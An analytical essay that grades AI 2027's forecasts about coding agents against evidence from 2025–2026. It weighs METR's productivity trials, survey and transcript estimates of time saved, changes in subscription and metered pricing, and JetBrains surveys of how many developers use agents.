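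AI 2027's only numerical forecast of how often agents' work would be right was for SWE-bench Verified, and the best agents of mid-2025 fell short of it. This is evidence against the impression that agents did better than expected. That impression is most plausible for small, well-described jobs that a developer had chosen with the agent's weaknesses in mind, which made up much of the work people gave agents in 2025. The evidence gives no reason to think that agents did better than AI 2027 expected when they were given whatever task came next, as an employee would be.

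## Testing whether the agents saved hours or days

When an agent fails, the developer has still spent time explaining the task and finding out that the result is wrong. A judge of AI 2027's claim that coding agents sometimes saved "hours or even days" therefore has to subtract that time:

net time saved = (chance of success × time the person would have taken) − time to instruct − time to review

Suppose a billing system has wrong dates throughout, and a developer would need 120 minutes to fix them by hand. Explaining the job to an agent takes 10 minutes, and reviewing the result takes 25. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time, it does 84 minutes' worth of work on average, so the developer saves 49 minutes after subtracting the 35 spent on instruction and review. If it succeeds 25% of the time, it does 30 minutes' worth on average, and the developer loses 5 minutes.

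| Agent's chance of success | Average time saved on the 120-minute task |
|---|---|
| 25% | −5 minutes |
| 29% | 0 |
| 50% | 25 minutes |
| 70% | 49 minutes |
| 90% | 73 minutes |

The formula includes only the developer's own time. The agent's running time doesn't reduce the savings if the developer does other work meanwhile, but a developer who sits and watches should subtract it too. The formula also assumes that review catches every failure, but a missed bug can take far more than 25 minutes to deal with later. Finally, it treats a failed attempt as worthless, although one that is half right may still be a useful start.

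In METR's time-horizon measurements, GPT-5 had an 80% chance in August 2025 of finishing a task that takes a person 25 minutes. If instruction and review take 10 minutes, it could save 10 minutes on average. At the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a person 4 hours 50 minutes. If instruction and review take an hour, it could save 85 minutes on average, and nearly four hours when it succeeds. A developer who already knows the code would save less, because METR based its task lengths on people new to each project.

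### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

In METR's first randomised trial, between February and June 2025, 16 developers who knew their code very well completed 246 tasks in open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

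Each developer listed bugs and features they wanted to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. METR paid them $150 an hour. They reported their own times and usually recorded their screens. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial tested AI under close supervision rather than a cloud agent like Devin.

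Developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39%, and those in machine learning 38%. At these averages, a developer using AI on a task that takes two hours without it would spend 143 minutes but believe it had taken 96.

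METR labelled what developers were doing in 84 hours of the recordings. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew better. The formula would predict this, because they would have finished those tasks quickly by hand.

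The result is out of date, because nobody doing serious work in late 2026 uses those models. The study also covered only 16 developers working on one kind of project, and Becker and colleagues warned that AI might speed developers up substantially in new projects or unfamiliar code. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, although METR saw no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it.

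The length of the tasks matters more than any of this for AI 2027's claim. METR asked for tasks of at most two hours and had developers split anything longer. An agent can save at most two hours on such a task, and only if the developer spends no time on it. The trial provides strong evidence about the average short task early in the year, but almost none about the occasional large saving that AI 2027 described.

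### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 and published the results in February (METR 2026). In it, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a slowdown. On a two-hour task, the average savings would be 22 minutes for the returning developers and 5 minutes for the new ones.

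METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because the developers and tasks most likely to show large savings were missing. More developers than before turned the study down because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held some tasks back for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

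Leaving long tasks out of the study can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with an agent. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer held back the long task, METR would measure no saving.

The refusals do not prove that AI saved time. The developers in the first trial also mistakenly thought it made them faster. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, which is a good reason to prefer it even when it is slower. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some people may have refused for that reason. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while one was running, found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

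### Counting what teams merge

Instead of assigning tasks at random, researchers can study the work that developers merge in their normal jobs. That work includes the long tasks that METR's participants held back, and it reflects any delays that agents cause for colleagues. Some studies use a natural experiment, in which some developers get access to a tool and others don't for reasons unrelated to their skill.

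Becker and colleagues review three field studies, two of them randomised, in which AI raised output by between 14% and 51%. The studies measured output by counting lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests, so they don't show whether anybody saved time. They also predate the agents of mid-2025. More recent evidence is mostly correlational. The blogger Dubach cites DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, which links AI adoption to teams shipping more changes but also to less stable software. If the extra changes cause extra repairs, a count of changes doesn't account for the time spent on those repairs.

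Epoch AI tried to convert merged work into hours. Its researchers took the pull requests of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository and had three language models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need for each one without AI. They then added up each contributor's estimated hours for each day. An engineer without AI can't do more than 24 hours of work in a day, so a daily total above 24 suggests a large time saving.

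| Quarter | Contributor-days | Share with at least 12 hours of estimated work | Share with at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

For 2025, this comes to about 11 days out of 1,101, among people whose job was building a coding agent. In the first half of 2026, it was about 116 days out of 1,757. The timing of the rise is more trustworthy than the level, because the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest on the typical pull request, and Epoch spread each pull request's hours evenly over the days on which someone committed code to it. Epoch treats the figures as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something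 simpler.

### Reading the transcripts

METR (2026) estimated time savings from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each session, counting failed work as zero. METR calculated the time spent with AI by adding up every 10-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. Dividing the first figure by the second gave savings factors from about 1.5 to about 13, depending on the person.

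These factors are much larger than anything in the trials. The staff member with the highest one kept an average of more than two main agents running at once, which METR's trials, designed around one task at a time, were poorly suited to measure. But METR calls the factors a soft upper bound, for several reasons:

- The language model usually guessed longer times than people did, in a check against 34 human estimates.
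- Staff chose the tasks on which they expected Claude Code to help. A person who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done that day, not four times.
- Staff did things they would otherwise have skipped. In one person's sample of eight pull requests, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

The last problem affects almost every measure of AI's benefits. If an agent builds a dashboard in 20 minutes that would have taken a day by hand, the savings factor is very large. But if the developer would never have built the dashboard by hand, using the agent took 20 minutes and saved none, though the dashboard may still be worth having. Transcripts can also miss time spent working with the agent, since a developer may read code for half an hour without typing a message. When Anthropic used a similar method on ordinary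 conversations with Claude, it warned that it could not see the time people spent on a task outside the conversation.

### What developers said about their own speed

Companies like surveys because they are cheap and can cover a whole job. When the AI Futures Project graded its scenario, it mentioned an Anthropic survey in which the median member of technical staff reported a twofold speed-up in coding. That would halve the time a coding task takes, and it seems to directly contradict METR's first trial.

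The survey deserves much less weight than the trial. The staff surveys in Anthropic's reports on its models of that period had fewer than 20 respondents, according to a footnote in a later survey by METR (2026). A LessWrong post by wunan reports that the respondents behind the twofold median were power users and that their mean was over threefold, which suggests that a few gave very high answers. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the size and framing of the report's staff survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk.

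| When | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users at Anthropic | Median of 2 times the coding speed |
| Late 2025 | 132 engineers at Anthropic | 50% more productivity |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff at Anthropic | Median of about 4 times the output |
| February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers, surveyed by METR | Median of 3 times the speed, but 1.4 to 2 times the value |

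The fourfold figure comes from staff with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. The larger late-2025 survey, which the technical publisher O'Reilly describes, covered similar work at the same company and produced a clearly lower number.

METR's survey is the most informative of the four because it asked about speed and value separately. Respondents said they worked three times as fast but that the value of their work had at most doubled, which fits the explanation that they spent some of their time on low-value extras. METR's own employees, who know the trial's results best, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work that METR could examine, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.

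Nobody knows how much to discount such answers. In the first trial, the developers believed they were working 1.25 times as fast, but the true figure was about 0.84, so their estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's heavy users made an error of the same size, the twofold speed-up they reported was actually about 1.3-fold. They were more experienced with agents than METR's developers and may have judged better, but a survey can't show whether they did.

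### What the makers' figures mean

Companies that sell coding agents usually publish output figures. Cognition has claimed a tenfold rise in its merged pull requests while its staff grew by about 40%, which is about a sevenfold rise per person. That may well be true, but a team that gives small jobs to an agent will merge many small pull requests, so a sevenfold rise doesn't mean that people finish seven weeks of their old work each week.

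Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Line counts would also have suggested a gain in METR's first trial, where developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour of work they had forecast but took 19% longer.

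Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the eightfold figure could mean for a person's whole job. The simplest version of the calculation is:

U = M^β

Here U is the rise in the value of a person's work, M is the rise in code output, and β is the share of time the person spent on coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is about 2.8, assuming every new line is as useful as the old ones. The gain is much less than eightfold because the person spends half the day on other things. It is smaller still if AI needs more lines for the same job, as the trial suggests. Kwa gets a U between 1.8 and 2.1 by assuming that AI needs 1.83 times as many lines and speeds up low-stakes code more than the rest. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the analysis.

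In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's code output per person was only 2.5 times the old level. The simple formula then gives a gain of about 1.6, or about 1.2 with the correction for longer code. Even at one of the most enthusiastic users of coding agents, the average gain at AI 2027's deadline was probably modest. (None of this is the speed-up of AI research as a whole, which also depends on computing power and which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines separately.)

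Two of Anthropic's individual cases are more useful than its average. In April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that nobody would have done otherwise, so it didn't save four years. In the other, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the problem, and in about two hours it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. Somebody had to fix those jobs, so the agent did save days, although Anthropic's figure for the work without AI is an estimate.

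SpaceX's AI unit made the most recent claim when it renamed Cursor. It said that a small team had used Grok Build's own agents to rewrite the product from scratch in a few weeks, instead of the several months it had first expected. *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reports this but not the team's size or the original plan, so the labour saved can't be calculated. If the plan had been for two engineers to work for four months, the rewrite would have taken about 35 person-weeks. Ten people working for three weeks would take 30 person-weeks, which would cut calendar time by more than 80% but labour by only 14%.

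The "several months" is also a forecast, and software teams are notoriously bad at predicting how long work will take. The project was a rewrite, like the rebuild of gotree, and rewrites suit agents unusually well. Part of the new interface was still in open beta when the company made the claim. The agents probably saved the team a good deal of time, but the announcement doesn't show whether they saved days or months.

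Agents can also raise output without saving time if they shift work to other people. Anthropic says human code review became a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code, and Smith describes verification as the growing bottleneck for Grok Build. The engineer who starts the agent may save an hour that two colleagues then spend reading the result. The formula accounts for this only if it counts everyone's review time.

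### "Sometimes" and on average

AI 2027's claim that agents would "sometimes" save hours or days can be true even if they slow developers down on average. Suppose a developer gives an agent a series of five-hour tasks, each requiring an hour of instruction and review, and the agent succeeds on 15% of them. The developer saves four hours on each success and loses an hour on each failure, for an average loss of 15 minutes per task.

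The claim "sometimes saving hours" gets the mark "true on time". By December 2025 agents could complete many tasks that take a person several hours, and the developer who kept 20-hour tasks out of METR's experiment described savings of this size. Perhaps one Claude Code session in 250 contained a two-hour job done in one go, according to the earlier estimate. That is too few to call such work common, but enough for "sometimes" because so many people use the tool. The mark is less secure than it should be, because nobody seems to have timed one of these large savings against a fair comparison. METR was best placed to do so, but its first trial excluded long tasks and many developers kept them out of the second.

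AI 2027's prediction that agents would save "even days" was partly true. Only about 1% of the Codex contributors' days in 2025 contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, and that estimate is an upper bound. The better examples of agents saving days date from 2026 and come from companies that make the agents.

If AI 2027 had claimed an average saving, it would have been wrong about 2025. The early tools slowed experienced developers down, and the best estimates for the later ones are savings of 5 to 22 minutes on a two-hour task, with a slowdown still possible. For 2026, this stronger claim is "partly true". Agents very probably made the average user faster by then, since they succeeded far more often on long tasks and METR's figures already leaned towards a speedup. But no trial has measured how much faster, and an average saving of hours per task remains unlikely because so many tasks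 are short. A developer who codes for 20 hours a week and works 18% faster saves over three hours a week, which may be what some people mean when they say that an agent saves them hours. However, AI 2027 was describing single code changes, so small savings that add up over a week would not meet its claim.

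## Working out what the agents cost

An agent is worth using only if the time it saves is worth more than its price, which AI 2027 put at "hundreds of dollars a month" for the best performance. Three prices could be used to test that claim. The first is the list price of a subscription, which is public and easy to compare between makers but doesn't show how much work the fee buys. The second is the metered bill that companies and heavy users pay for the text a model processes. This is closer to the cost of the work, but few companies publish their bills. The third is the price of a fixed level of ability, which AI 2027 expected in a footnote to keep falling steeply. This is the best measure of technical progress, but it doesn't appear on invoices, so analysts have to work it out from benchmark scores.

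Between April 2025 and the end of 2026, list prices at the top of the market mostly stayed the same, companies' bills per developer rose severalfold, and the price of a given level of ability fell.

### What the top plans cost

AI 2027 quoted Devin's price as $500 a month. On the day the scenario was published, Cognition announced a plan starting at $20 in *Devin 2.0* (2025). VentureBeat reported that customers would pay $2.25 for each unit of computing the agent used, so $20 bought about nine units and 200 units cost $450. The new plan made Devin much cheaper to try but not to use heavily. Cognition also kept a $500 plan for teams for another year.

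| Date | Maker | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2025 | Cognition | Entry price for Devin falls to $20 |
| 9 April 2025 | Anthropic | New Max plans at $100 and $200 |
| 16 June 2025 | Cursor | New Ultra plan at $200 |
| 14 April 2026 | Cognition | $500 team plan ends; top individual plan costs $200 |
| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI | New $500 plan above the $200 one |
| 30 October 2026 | Anthropic | $200 plan becomes "Ultra" at the same price |

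Six days after AI 2027 appeared, Anthropic introduced a plan at $200 a month, the price OpenAI was already charging. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Offers $200 Monthly Chatbot Subscription* (2025) describes the plan as allowing 20 times as many queries as the standard one. Cursor followed in June with a plan at the same price and multiple. Willison (2025) noticed the pattern of ten times the price for 20 times the use, and thought most professional engineers could justify one such plan but not two.

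The top plans of late 2026 are similar. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500, and the $500 plan adds a faster version of GPT-6 Astra and the largest allowance. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists plans at $20, $100 and $200. Subscribers on the $20 plan can use Fable, the company's strongest public model, only by buying extra credits, while those on the $100 plan can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it. So a developer who wants the best model all day needs one of the more expensive plans, much as AI 2027 described.

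AI 2027 also predicted that top prices would keep rising, but list prices offer little support for that. OpenAI raised its highest price from $200 to $500, Anthropic did not change its own, and Cognition replaced its $500 plan with cheaper ones.

### Why agents strained the flat fees

Makers measure the use of a model in tokens, units of text that are usually a little shorter than a word. A chat question and its answer might take 1,000. An agent needs far more, because the model remembers nothing between steps, so at every step the harness has to send it the whole history of the task again. If each step adds a tokens to the history, the model reads this many tokens over n steps:

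T = a × n × (n + 1) / 2

If the agent needs 50 steps to fix the dates on the Japanese billing page, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of code, commands and error messages, the history ends up 100,000 tokens long. But the model rereads the history at every step, so it reads 2.55 million tokens in total, as many as 2,550 chat questions would take. A job with twice as many steps takes about four times as many tokens.

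Caching makes this affordable. The model's maker stores the history that the model has already processed and charges much less for reading it again. If rereading costs a tenth of the normal price, the 50-step job costs as much as 345,000 tokens at the normal price, about a seventh of what it would cost without caching. That is still as much as several hundred chat questions, and a developer can start several such jobs in a morning.

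Under a flat fee, the maker pays for heavy use. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude's paid plans, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. In the notice, which Willison (2025) reproduced, the company said some customers ran Claude Code day and night, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan.

In June 2026, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis ran long coding jobs on each plan until they hit the weekly limit. TechSpot reports that a fully used $200 plan was worth up to about $14,000 a month from OpenAI and $8,000 from Anthropic, at the prices those companies charge developers who pay by the token. Few people use that much, and the companies' own costs are presumably below their list prices. Still, Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) estimated in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* that subscriptions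 bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40% of the computing power it uses to serve its models.

The title of that analysis indicates that by October Anthropic's plans had become far more generous than OpenAI's. The announced changes explain only part of the reversal. OpenAI had halved the allowance on new $200 plans, and Anthropic had raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 25%, as Saini (2026) reported in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*. Applying those two changes to the June figures gives $7,000 for OpenAI and $10,000 for Anthropic, a ratio of 1.4 rather than five. Differences in the models and jobs tested may account for some of the rest. The makers may also have changed how much of the allowance a given model uses, which Megalaa and colleagues point out they can do without telling anyone. A $200 plan is therefore an unreliable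 unit for comparing costs from month to month, even when its price stays the same.

OpenAI's cut followed a surge in demand. The company stopped selling its $200 plan to new customers on 10 September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, and reopened it three weeks later with about half the old usage allowance, measured in dollars. OpenAI argued that cheaper models and the end of a five-hour usage cap should make up for the difference (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*). That would be true for a developer whose jobs now cost half as much to run, but one who always switches to the newest and most expensive model would get less done for $200. Existing subscribers moved to the lower allowance at the end of October (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*).

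### The move to metered billing

Cursor was the first of the main makers to pass the cost on, though clumsily. Its $20 plan had included 500 requests a month, and each request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two. A Sonnet request therefore cost 8 cents, whether it was to rename a variable or build a feature. Cursor found that the hardest requests cost it about ten times as much as simple ones. On 16 June 2025 it changed the plan to include $20 worth of model use at the model makers' per-token prices, and billed customers for anything beyond that. If a demanding agent request uses a dollar's worth of tokens, the plan now covered 20 of them instead of 250.

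Many customers did not understand the change until they saw their bills. Cursor apologised and refunded unexpected charges for the first 19 days. Subscribers could still use the agent without limit if they let Cursor choose the model, so the new price applied mainly to people who wanted a particular leading model. Willison was premature in taking the episode as a sign that investors might soon stop paying for developers' tokens, given how much a $200 plan was still worth a year later.

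Metered billing became common in 2026. GitHub (2026) moved all Copilot plans to it on 1 June. It explained that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could previously cost the user the same, and that GitHub had absorbed much of the difference. The $10 plan kept its price but now included $10 of credits. Simple code completions remained free, so the metered charges applied mostly to agents. From December, OpenAI counts ChatGPT and Codex use against a single allowance measured in tokens (OpenAI, *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*).

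Anthropic went further with businesses. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* describes a switch from flat fees of $40 or $200 per user to a $20 fee per developer, with all tokens billed on top. The flat fees had worked only while most users consumed a small part of what they paid for, which stopped being true when agents began running in scripts. A company now saves money on developers who rarely use the agent, but it has to predict a bill that one badly written script can inflate overnight.

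### What companies spent per developer

The best public averages come from Anthropic, which has the billing records of companies that pay for Claude Code by the token. The first column is from Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* in July 2025, and the second is from the version online in August 2026.

| Spending per developer | July 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average per day | $6 | $13 |
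| Level that 90% of users stay below, per day | $12 | $30 |
| Average per month | $50–60 | $150–250 |

The monthly average grew faster than the daily one. Dividing the monthly average by the daily one gives eight to ten days of use a month in 2025 and about 12 to 19 in 2026, so developers seem to have used the agent on more days and spent more per day. The 2025 average was for Sonnet 4, which was not Anthropic's best model at the time. But even in 2025, the highest-spending tenth of users spent over $12 a day, or over $240 in a month of 20 working days. By 2026 the top tenth was spending over $600 a month.

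Some companies pay much more than this. SemiAnalysis estimated that Meta was spending at least about $50,000 a year per employee at list prices, or roughly $4,200 a month. This is an outsider's estimate, and it averages over all employees, so it is a poor guide to spending on a typical developer. A customer of Meta's size may well get a discount, but it would have to be about 90% to bring the figure down to a few hundred dollars a month.

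Uber is the clearest case of a company that misjudged the cost. It had encouraged engineers to use AI tools, especially Claude Code, and ranked teams by how much they used them. It then spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to Fortune (2026). Andrew Macdonald, its chief operating officer, said that the spending was harder to justify without a direct link to useful features for customers. Ranking teams by usage could not show such a link, and it gave engineers a reason to use more tokens than their work needed.

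Uber's next steps show how much of a bill depends on habits. By August its technology chief told reporters that the cost per token had come down, as Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) lists several of the measures:

- Uber capped interactive sessions at 400,000 tokens, even for models that can handle a million. Since the model rereads the history at every step, each further step in a very long session is expensive.
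- It kept cached text for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often left sessions idle for longer than that and then paid full price to have the history read again.
- Engineers could see the running cost of a session in their terminals.
- The company tried open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for some of the work.

Fortune also mentions reports that Microsoft was cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences and moving engineers to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. This is weaker evidence about cost, because Microsoft owns GitHub and so has other reasons to prefer Copilot.

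### The cost of a merged change

Neither a subscription price nor a token bill says what a finished piece of work costs. For that, the fees and the reviewers' time have to be spread over the changes that the team actually merges:

cost per merged change = (fees + tasks × review cost per task) / merged changes

A developer on a $200-a-month plan gives an agent 40 tasks in a month, and the team merges 28 of the results. The fees come to about $7 per merged change. Reviewing each result takes 20 minutes, whether or not the team merges it. At $90 an hour, review costs $30 per task, or $1,200 for the month. That adds about $43 per merged change, for a total of about $50.

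| Change to the example | Cost per merged change |
|---|---|
| None | $50 |
| The plan costs $500 instead of $200 | $61 |
| The team merges 34 changes instead of 28 | $41 |
| Review takes 10 minutes instead of 20 | $29 |

In this example, halving the review time saves twice as much money as switching to a plan two and a half times as expensive adds. This is why a developer can sensibly pay for the top plan if it makes the agent's work even slightly easier to check, and why makers sell automated review. Cognition's *New self-serve plans for Devin* (2026) gives $2 to $3 as the expected cost of a typical run of the company's review tool. At $90 an hour, saving the human reviewer two minutes covers that cost.

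The $50 is worth 33 minutes of the developer's time, so the agent saves money on changes that would have taken longer than that by hand. The threshold is somewhat higher once the time spent writing instructions is included. Like the formula for time saved, the example leaves out missed bugs, and it assumes that someone reads every change. For a team that merges changes without reading them, the same formula gives $7, but the real cost is higher if something breaks.

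### The price of a fixed level of ability

AI 2027's footnote assumed that the price of a given ability would fall 50-fold a year, which means halving roughly every nine weeks. At that rate, work that cost $200 in April 2025 would cost $4 a year later and about 30 cents by December 2026.

Subscribers don't see that fall in their bills, because makers tend to replace an old model with a better one and keep the price the same. OpenAI's $200 fee didn't change while the time horizon of the best models grew from under an hour to about a work week.

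The spread of prices at a single date is easier to see. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, compared two Meta models in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...* (2026). Muse Wonder scored 44 on its general index of ability, and Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of the cost per task. The top model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. The factor of 50 is a coincidence and doesn't confirm the footnote, because the two models have different scores and were compared in the same month. Testing the footnote would require the lowest price for the same score on two dates, preferably on coding tasks.

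Other evidence supports the forecast's direction but not its speed. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports that SemiAnalysis expects AI companies could soon offer models at the level of Claude Opus 4.8 for $20 a month at a profit, although the newest models would still cost far more to run.

Switching to a cheaper model does not always save money. If the developer in the example paid by the token and switched to a model that cost a fiftieth as much, the month's fees would drop from $200 to $4. Review would still cost $1,200, so the cost per merged change would fall below the original $50 only if the team merged at least 25 of the 40 changes, compared with 28 before. A company with a very large token bill has more to gain from a cheap model. Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* recommends having a small model do most of the task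 and call on a stronger one at key moments, such as checking the work before it ships.

### The marks for individuals and for companies

For individual subscribers the claim is "true on time". Throughout 2025 a heavy user of the leading agents paid about $200 a month at OpenAI, Anthropic or Cursor, and the top plans of late 2026 still cost between $200 and $500. The forecast only required existing prices to last, though a price war could have proved it wrong. Some plans, such as Cursor's, gave light users the same models for $20 a month, and only all-day use cost hundreds.

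For companies, the prediction that agents would cost hundreds of dollars a month is "partly true". In mid-2025 the average bill was $50 to $60 a month per developer, though the heaviest users were already above $200. By 2026 the average had reached the hundreds, and at Meta it was probably in the thousands. AI 2027 was referring to subscriptions, but many companies have replaced these with metered billing, which has no natural ceiling when developers can run as many agents as they like.

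## Counting how many professional developers used them

In September 2025 Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year, according to an Anthropic statement that AI Futures Project quoted in its grading. That would take about 208,000 customers if each paid $200 a month, or about 2.1 million if each paid $20, so revenue alone can't show how many developers use an agent. Researchers can instead ask developers or search public code for the signatures that agents leave, but each method has its own errors.

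| Method | What it counts | Counts too many when | Counts too few when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | People who say they use an agent | Enthusiasts answer more often, or people call a chatbot an agent | People use an agent inside their editor and don't think of it as one |
| Signatures in public code | Commits, pull requests or projects that an agent has signed | A few heavy users produce thousands of commits | Developers switch the signature off, or the code is private |
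| Makers' revenue | Money | Each customer spends more than before | Customers use free plans or get large discounts |

Surveys are the best way to test AI 2027's claim, because they count people at work and can measure how often those people use an agent. Signatures and revenue are more useful as checks on the surveys, since neither depends on what developers remember or how they understand a question.

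### The JetBrains surveys

JetBrains, which makes code editors, has surveyed developers every year for a decade and now runs a shorter survey about AI between the annual ones. Both cover people who write code in their jobs, and about 90% of respondents are developers, programmers or software engineers. JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) reports on the January 2026 survey, which had over 10,000 respondents. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* reports on the May to July survey, which had over 15,000.

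In April to June 2025, just after AI 2027 came out, roughly 3% of professional developers used Claude Code at work. By January 2026 the share was 18%, 1.5 times the September figure, which implies about 12% in September. In May to July 2026 it was 39%, and 47% in the United States.

| Tool | Used at work, January 2026 | Used at work, May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
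| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |
| JetBrains' own AI tools | 11% | about 9% |
| Google Antigravity | 6% | 6% |

Copilot's share was also 29% in mid-2025, so its whole decline came after January. Cursor's share fell most in China, from 28% to 16%. The share of developers who had heard of Codex rose from 27% in January to 65% by the summer.

These shares include every use of a tool, so the 21% includes developers who only accept Copilot's suggestions for the next line, which is using an assistant rather than an agent. The shares for Claude Code and Codex are better evidence of agent use, because neither tool is much use to someone who doesn't want an agent.

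JetBrains found most of its January respondents through Instagram advertisements and, in China, through the platform Zhihu. The advertisements didn't mention AI, to avoid attracting enthusiasts or sceptics. JetBrains set a quota for each region, then weighted the answers to make each group count for its true share of all developers. For example, if 60% of respondents use JetBrains editors but only 30% of all developers do, each of their answers counts as 0.5 (30 / 60) and everyone else's counts as 1.75 (70 / 40). If 50% of the JetBrains users and 30% of the others use a certain agent, the raw result is 42% and the weighted result is 36%.

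JetBrains weighted its mid-2026 survey by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its own products. With 15,000 answers, chance alone would move a figure like 39% by only about a point. The larger danger is that developers who enjoy trying new tools may be more willing to answer questions about tools. JetBrains has estimates of how many developers live in each region, but nobody can weight for enjoyment of new tools because nobody knows how many developers share it.

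JetBrains also sells coding tools, and both posts advertise its AI products, including an environment for running several companies' agents side by side and a system for managing them across a business. The comparison between tools is more trustworthy than the total, because JetBrains benefits if companies believe that every developer now uses agents but gains nothing from reporting that Claude Code has four times as many users as its own AI tools, or that its own share has slipped.

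### Two different figures of 90%

JetBrains reported that in January 2026, 90% of developers regularly used at least one AI tool for coding at work, including chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its figure for May to July 2026 was also 90%, but it counted only developers who used coding agents at least weekly. In the same period, 68% used them daily.

The use of agents was rising quickly. In January only 74% of developers used AI tools made specially for developers, a category that includes assistants as well as agents, so the share using agents must have been lower. Treating both figures as being about agents wrongly suggests that uptake had peaked by January and then stood still. Quoting the January figure as evidence about agents in 2025 is a worse mistake, because it gives AI 2027 credit for uptake that came half a year after its deadline.

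The mid-2026 figure of 90% may be too high. The shares for the six tools in the table, plus 7% for the open-source agent OpenCode, add up to 110%, but many developers use more than one of these tools and some use only the autocomplete. A 90% share would therefore mean that either many developers use agents outside this list or some respondents counted an assistant as an agent.

### How much of the code agents wrote

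Weekly users include both developers who give an agent one small job a week and developers who no longer write any code themselves. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* uses the same mid-2026 survey to distinguish between them. JetBrains asked developers what percentage of the code they had produced for work in the previous month came entirely from agents, what percentage they wrote with some AI assistance, and what percentage they wrote without any.

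The average shares of code were 47% from agents, 38% with assistance and 27% by hand, which add up to 112%. Most of the excess probably arose because developers picked ranges, such as 1–20% or 81–99%, and JetBrains replaced each range with a value near its middle. For example, if agents write 90% of a developer's code, and the developer writes 6% with assistance and 4% by hand, the first answer counts as 90% but the other two count as 10.5% each, for a total of 111%.

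Some developers also gave inconsistent answers, for instance by counting the same code under two headings. JetBrains removed a response only if the low ends of its ranges added up to more than 150% or the high ends added up to less than 80%, which left many milder cases in the data. Scaling the averages to add up to 100% gives roughly 42%, 34% and 24%. This assumes the excess is spread evenly, which nobody can check from the averages.

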